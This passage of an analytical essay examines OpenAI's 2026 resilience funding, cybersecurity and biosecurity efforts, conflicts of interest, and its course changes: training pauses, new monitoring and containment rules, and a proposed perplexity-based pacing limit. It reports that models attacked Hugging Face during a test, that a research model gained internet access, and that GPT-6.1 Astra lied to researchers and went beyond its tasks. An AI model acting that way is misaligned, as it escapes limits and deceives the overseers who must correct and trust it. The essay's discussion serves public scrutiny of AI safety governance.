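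OpenAI's own contribution has mostly been software. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, published on 29 May 2026, it announced that it was opening its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to more vetted developers and US government partners. Such a model might help scientists design a drug or interpret an unfamiliar genome, but people still have to install physical defences such as filters. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI*, the company has also given the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, a grant for an international system to share warnings about biological threats from AI.

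The Foundation granted $17.2 million to SecureBio, a nonprofit that uses broad genetic monitoring to look for new pathogens, to expand its detection network and get results faster. Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every three days, an alarm raised nine days earlier comes when only an eighth as many people are infected. But an early alarm saves lives only if health officials act on it, and they may hesitate to close schools over an unfamiliar genetic sequence.

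SecureBio argues that the world will soon need defenses that don't depend on any one company's safeguards. It notes that AI's measured abilities in biology and cybersecurity tend to grow together. Because AI systems have already broken into real companies' computers, it thinks a similar jump in biology could come quickly. SecureBio infers this from test scores, and making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill that a chatbot can't easily supply. But biological defenses take years to build, so waiting for a clearer warning would be a mistake.

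### Finding software flaws faster than people fix them

Altman's second example is cybersecurity, where AI has already changed the work of both attackers and defenders. OpenAI's models are good at finding flaws, as GPT-6 Cyber's results on the Linux kernel showed.

By mid-November, people had recorded more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, over twice the number for all of 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, but that share has hardly changed, so twice as many flaws means roughly twice as many exploited.

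Fixing flaws is much slower than finding them. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws its AI has found. VulnCheck's review of the list counted 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 4% of them. Some of the reports were probably recent, and the figure should rise as people work through them. But many maintainers are volunteers, who also get reports from users of OpenAI's and Google's models.

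After someone reports a software flaw, a maintainer has to confirm that it is real, write a fix, and check that the fix doesn't break other programs. Then everyone who uses the software has to install the fix. AI can help a lot with the maintainer's part, but a hospital may have to take a scanner out of service to update it, and an old scanner may never get an update.

Even so, I'm more optimistic about software than about biology, because a developer can copy a finished fix to millions of machines almost for free. Altman also wants to train models to help people write safer code, which could matter even more in the long run because it would prevent flaws that would otherwise need patching.

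On 3 September, the day it released Astra, OpenAI pledged $1 billion to help the defenders of essential services. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, the money covers subsidized access to its cyber products, training, technical support and partnerships. The Straits Times reports that the program will start with American operators and later expand abroad.

This is a useful program aimed at the right people. Large banks can pay for their own defenses, while a small water company may have one employee who looks after all its computers. But the $1 billion is subsidized access, not cash, and providing it may cost OpenAI much less than the price it would normally charge. Some recipients may also become paying customers. The water company's employee may need a colleague more than a better model, so the training and technical support could be the most valuable part.

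### The Foundation's money for resilience

In the principles, Altman promises to make "significant use" of the Foundation's resources for resilience. In its first tax filing since the restructuring, the Foundation valued its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion as of the end of 2025, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That included $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares.

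The Foundation's $25 billion pledge of October 2025 covers both curing diseases and AI resilience, and the Foundation hasn't announced how it will divide the money. It also gave no time frame, WDBO reported. In March 2026, Taylor said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across all its programs. At $1 billion a year, it would take 25 years to spend $25 billion, even if every dollar counted toward the pledge.

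It has announced these grants and programs:

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | All grants, to more than 200 organizations | About $41 million |
| April 2026 | Research on Alzheimer's disease | $100 million |
| May 2026 | Jobs and the economy | $250 million |
| June 2026 | AI resilience | More than $130 million, not yet final |
| September 2026 | Public data for health research | More than $125 million |

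The jobs figure comes from Heath, and the health data figure from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026). Resilience makes up a little over a fifth of the roughly $605 million announced in 2026. The full total is higher, as by early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT Home's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

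For a new organization, that is quick. The Foundation had only about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025, its wealth is in shares of a private company, and it had to hire people who could choose good grants. But $130 million is small next to the problem and the Foundation's assets, and is about as much cash as OpenAI was on track to use up in a day in 2026. The Foundation is legally a public charity, so it is exempt from the rule that American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year. At that rate, it would pay out more than $8 billion a year.

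The program's priorities have also shifted. In March, Taylor listed children, biosecurity and model safety as the first areas for resilience. Zaremba had added cybersecurity by June, after Altman used it as one of his two examples in the principles.

Zaremba promised to share details of the $130 million soon. SecureBio has announced its own grant, but in the second half of September the OpenAI Foundation still presented his June post as the latest news on its resilience program.

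### Conflicts of interest

Almost all of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it could lose far more than the cost of a grant if researchers it funded found a danger in OpenAI's models that delayed a release. Not For Private Gain warned in November 2025 that the resilience program might avoid safety research that could expose risks in OpenAI's models and might favor job training that teaches people to use ChatGPT. The overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's makes both problems worse.

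A job advertisement from the OpenAI Foundation gives a more practical example. The Foundation wants someone to manage its relationship with OpenAI's business and secure tokens and model access, as part of a program that supplies AI resources to grantees. If the Foundation buys OpenAI's services for its grantees, charitable money becomes revenue for the company. Researchers need compute, and the job also involves dealing with other suppliers, but the Foundation could avoid much of the problem by giving grantees cash and letting them choose a provider.

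SecureBio is a good test case for conflicts of interest, because a separate division of it evaluates AI models, including OpenAI's, for biological risks. The grant pays only for detection. SecureBio says it made clear that the money would not influence what it says about anyone's models, and that the Foundation fully agreed. This separation is sensible, but both divisions belong to one organization, which may want another grant when this one runs out. Long grants with no renewal decision partway through would reduce the pressure to please the Foundation. The Foundation could also let an outside panel choose who receives its model safety grants, where the conflict is worst.

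### Who should pay for defense

The main objection to resilience is that AI companies create the risks while much of the work and expense of defending against them falls on others. When AI models find thousands of software flaws, volunteers have to write the fixes and hospitals have to install them. If a model makes it easier to create a pathogen, schools need cleaner air. None of these groups agreed to the extra work, and most of them earn nothing from selling AI. A lab may also be less careful if it expects others to deal with the consequences.

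OpenAI's defenders can reply that the risks would come even if OpenAI stopped building models, so hospitals would still need better security. Google, Anthropic and the Chinese labs are building similar models, and some of the Chinese ones are open. In an early example, two graduate students published their own version of GPT-2 in August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model. They had trained it with about $50,000 worth of computing time.

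This reply is a good argument for building defences, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them. If three factories pollute a river, each owner can truthfully say that the river would still be dirty without his factory, which is a reason to charge all three.

It also leaves out timing. A frontier lab affects when a danger arrives, even if it can't prevent it. If open models trail the best closed ones by several months, defenders need to do their work in that time. If open models also progress partly by copying the leaders, then a leading lab that moves faster lets criminals download the same abilities sooner.

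Altman's offer to use the Foundation's money doesn't fully answer the objection either, because the Foundation already holds that money for the benefit of humanity. When it pays for defenses against risks from OpenAI's products, a charity is covering a business cost while the other shareholders keep their share of any profits. The company's $1 billion for cyber defenders is better in this respect, because the company itself bears whatever it costs.

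It would be fairer to charge every large AI developer a levy and have independent experts decide how to spend the money. A 1% levy on the $105 billion in revenue that OpenAI forecasts for 2027 would raise about $1 billion, as much as the Foundation planned to invest in all its programs in its first year of large-scale giving. OpenAI's rivals would pay too, so contributing wouldn't put it at a disadvantage.

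## Adaptability: how OpenAI changed course after April 2026

Nobody knows which AI dangers will arrive first or which defenses will work, so OpenAI will have to change some of its plans. Altman's fifth principle, adaptability, is that OpenAI will update its positions as it learns more. He promises that the company will be transparent about "when, how, and why" its operating principles change.

A promise like this is hard to get right. Suppose OpenAI pledged to release no model until an outside tester had approved it, and a week before a big launch the tester found a serious problem. If OpenAI could drop the pledge that week, the pledge wouldn't protect people when they needed it.

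But a rule that nobody can change may soon be out of date. The Charter's promise to help a careful rival is poorly suited to a race in which several labs keep overtaking each other. Newer rules become outdated too. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards before the release of a model with "High" abilities, but required them during development only at the next level, "Critical". Fifteen months later, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release.

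### Promises that bind and can still change

One solution is a notice period, like the 21 days' notice that California gets before OpenAI can change its mission. A similar delay for safety rules would stop OpenAI from dropping one in the week before a launch. The delay could apply only to loosening rules, because delaying stricter ones would do harm. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI needed stricter rules immediately. However, some changes would both tighten and loosen rules, including the trade of empowerment for resilience that Altman imagines.

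Outside approval is stronger, because someone outside the company has to agree to the change. Under the Preparedness Framework, a group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, and top management can accept or reject them. The Safety and Security Committee, which oversees these decisions, is the closest thing OpenAI has to an outside approver, although the two boards share members.

Altman promises only to explain changes, which is the weakest of the three. Explaining a change doesn't prevent it, though a company may hesitate to make a change it would be embarrassed to explain. California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, while the Preparedness Framework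 sets out the company's own approach. OpenAI might therefore be able to loosen the Preparedness Framework without having to justify the change under SB 53.

Altman's promise also covers only "operating principles", so OpenAI could pause a training run for a month and tell nobody without breaking the promise. But he wrote that OpenAI would "learn quickly and course-correct", so it is fair to ask how quickly and openly it did so in 2026.

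### The changes from August to November

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Reason OpenAI gave | How soon | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August (announced) | Two-week pause in some training; largest planned run on hold | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible "Critical" cyber abilities | About a month after the attack | OpenAI |
| 18 August | Stricter monitoring and security; plan to revise the Preparedness Framework | The same events, and rapid progress in research | About a month after the attack | OpenAI |
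| 6–9 September | Call for shared rules on when to slow or stop | A jump in capabilities | Within a week of Astra's release | OpenAI |
| 20 September–1 October | Pause in training and testing the most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Unclear | Unclear; OpenAI gave the dates by 18 November |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved | Poor results in alignment tests | Before its planned October release | *The Wall Street Journal*; OpenAI confirmed it that day |
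| 18 November | Safety rules covering training, staff use and release | Risks at each stage of a model's life | Seven weeks after the September pause | OpenAI |
| 30 November | Proposal that labs agree on limits | Keeping people in control | Twelve weeks after the September call | OpenAI |

By June 2026, according to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki had softened their goal for March 2028 from a fully autonomous AI researcher to AI doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research "in tandem" with people. They wrote that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, but The Decoder couldn't tell whether they had changed course for social or technical reasons.

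### The August pause and the new safety rules

OpenAI reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack but told the public about the training pause late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running frontier models on research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then restarted each kind of work as it judged it safe. According to the paper, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and earning rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The paper describes this pause in the past tense, so it was probably over before outsiders heard of it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported the news the same day.

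Some of what OpenAI did that month followed an old rule. On 7 August it told Axios that it would slow work on Astra, its most important upcoming product, because it couldn't rule out "Critical" cyber abilities based on preliminary tests. The Preparedness Framework required the slowdown, but OpenAI had written that rule itself and could have rewritten it.

The new monitoring rules went further. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the work being monitored. Since OpenAI is short of compute, using that much on monitoring is better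 evidence of seriousness than a statement of concern.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took the announcement as an admission that OpenAI's rulebook was outdated. OpenAI wrote only that it would "evolve" the framework, but it did admit that its monitoring had missed some training and tests in which models used tools. eWeek's reading is blunt but mostly fair.

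In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) argued that the nonprofit had to answer for how quickly OpenAI resumed training and testing the same models after only a partial fix. The campaign group said the agreements with the attorneys general covered this sort of decision. Its concern soon looked justified. In August OpenAI had described new controls meant to keep a single compromised program from reaching the internet, but about a month later a research model gained limited internet access and OpenAI had to pause again. OpenAI had only begun to install the controls, so they may have been unfinished rather than badly designed, but that is also a reason to wait longer before restarting.

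### The September call to slow the race

On 6 September, three days after OpenAI released Astra, Pachocki published an essay, "An Alien Mind". *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) quotes his view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed "for much longer".

In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published three days later, Lehane (2026) called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. He wanted Congress to pass mandatory rules and the labs to start on voluntary ones in the meantime. He also endorsed four California bills, on independent safety assessors, AI auditors, chatbots for young people, and screening by companies that make DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills before, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

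This is the clearest case of OpenAI doing what Altman promised, because it announced a change of position, dated it and gave a reason. The announcement would have mattered more a few months earlier, since California's legislature had already passed all four bills and the main thing left to influence was the governor's signature. Bores was also suspicious of the wider campaign, pointing out that tech companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite.

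Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected instead that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. That is a serious argument against a year-long pause but a much weaker one against a two-week pause, because the best Chinese models are some months behind.

Altman wanted rivals to slow down as well. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that he had raised the idea of a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. The press seems to have disclosed the idea first. Nine days after the report, OpenAI began its September pause without any such agreement, so a lab can evidently stop alone for a short time. OpenAI later wrote that the pause had "a real competitive cost". The company was so short of compute that month that it had stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, and pausing training may have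 freed some chips for customers. Even so, delaying its best models was probably expensive.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. People expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, however, the model didn't reliably follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved it. The company confirmed this the same day, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

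Shelving a nearly finished product is stronger evidence than calling for caution. But a model that lies about its work is also a bad product, and customers would have complained. A harder test would be a model that customers loved and whose failures they would never notice. The decision also seems to have set OpenAI back only about a month, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

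### Disclosure, safety cases and the November rules

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of models misbehaving, the earliest from October 2025, nearly a year before. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also adopted deadlines for disclosure. It will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve, while complex ones may take longer.

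These deadlines are much better than a general promise of transparency because outsiders can check them once they know when OpenAI found the problem. But they are voluntary, and an employee who thinks the company is wrongly keeping an incident quiet can appeal to senior leadership but not to anyone outside it. The September pause began four days later, and it is unclear whether OpenAI disclosed the incident behind it within the new limits.

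On the day OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough to operate, like those that aviation and nuclear power companies prepare. OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for a nuclear plant.

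OpenAI set out the new arrangements more fully in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November. It now trains frontier models with no live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. It has also introduced safety cases and reviews each model before staff can use it and again before release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that if monitoring detects a model reaching the internet, the system stops the job automatically. A central control can also stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

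In August, OpenAI's targets allowed up to an hour between the first sign of serious trouble and a pause. The 35 seconds are counted from when someone gives the order, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the automatic stop removes the wait for an order in one of the most dangerous cases. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases, which is consistent with them having an effect.

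### The proposal to limit how far AI exceeds people

In October, in OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company promised to share concrete policy proposals for "pacing the frontier" soon. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The plan would work roughly like this:

1. The labs measure their models with a shared yardstick.
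2. They agree on a limit.
3. Each lab stays below the limit until it can show that it has good enough safeguards for stronger models.
4. The limits rise as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But OpenAI didn't specify where that threshold should be, who would check that labs respected it or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that rises as safeguards improve is still a limit. But it is a reasonable description of the plan as it stood, because OpenAI hadn't set a number that a lab could exceed.

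OpenAI's preferred metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. The model assigns a probability to each token in a passage. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). If a model gives the four tokens in a passage probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

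Pachocki had proposed the measure the week before and published OpenAI's own scores, even though this gave competitors a clearer view of its progress. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes an employee of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, who thought perplexity was a much better basis for pacing than compute alone. As algorithms improve, a lab can build a stronger model with the same compute, so a limit on compute would gradually stop restraining labs.

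Perplexity scores are hard to compare across labs because labs divide text into tokens differently. If two models both give a sentence a probability of 1/4,096, the one that splits it into six tokens gets a perplexity of 4 and the one that splits it into four gets 8, though neither predicts the sentence better. Labs could fix this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on a common set of texts that none of them had used in training.

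A bigger problem is that the measure applies only to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little by OpenAI's own figures. Most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining and from models that reason before they answer. If labs had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4, OpenAI could still have built nearly everything it released through 2025. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's graph was partly due to measurement error. Mowshowitz doubted this, but OpenAI admits that it tested on a small amount of text.

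Perplexity also can't measure how far AI exceeds people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. Language models have predicted the next token better than people for years, even when they were worse at almost everything else. The labs would still need tests of research, hacking or persuasion to connect a perplexity score to human abilities.

### Anthropic's reply

Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its scores too, and it did so four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss curve of Anthropic's models and offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures. He called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them toward more reinforcement learning,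 which loss doesn't measure.

A limit on perplexity alone could encourage labs to do more frontier reinforcement learning. This is especially worrying because OpenAI said in August that it considered such runs among its highest-risk work, and it paused that kind of training first.

Anthropic had suggested other measures in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a lab divides its compute. These are harder to compare between companies than a single score, but they relate more directly to the danger Kaplan most wants to avoid, AI systems improving themselves without human oversight. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and such evaluators could do the checking that OpenAI's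 proposal assigns to no one.

### Whether the principles themselves have changed

The November proposal fits the April text. In April, Altman expected periods when labs would need to collaborate before proceeding, and in November he suggested how they might do it. He had also imagined trading some empowerment for resilience, as a limit on AI's capabilities would do.

In April, Altman worried mostly about who would control superintelligence and did not propose any limit on it relative to people. OpenAI now calls for progress past each threshold to depend on proven safeguards, and Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They say every frontier lab should be willing to make this commitment. It is closer in spirit to the Charter, in which OpenAI was willing to stop, than to anything in the 2026 principles.

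The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the democratization principle. Altman and Brockman think society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but they want the labs to agree on the limits. If a few companies set those limits among themselves, they will have made one of the most important decisions about AI without the democratic process Altman asked for in April.

OpenAI has not presented any of this as a revision of the five principles. On 26 August, after the first pause, *Our principles* still showed its original date and no note of an edit, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has changed the text since. The company has explained most of its changes of course in separate posts, usually with a date and a reason. The April post does not mention the pauses or the proposed limits.
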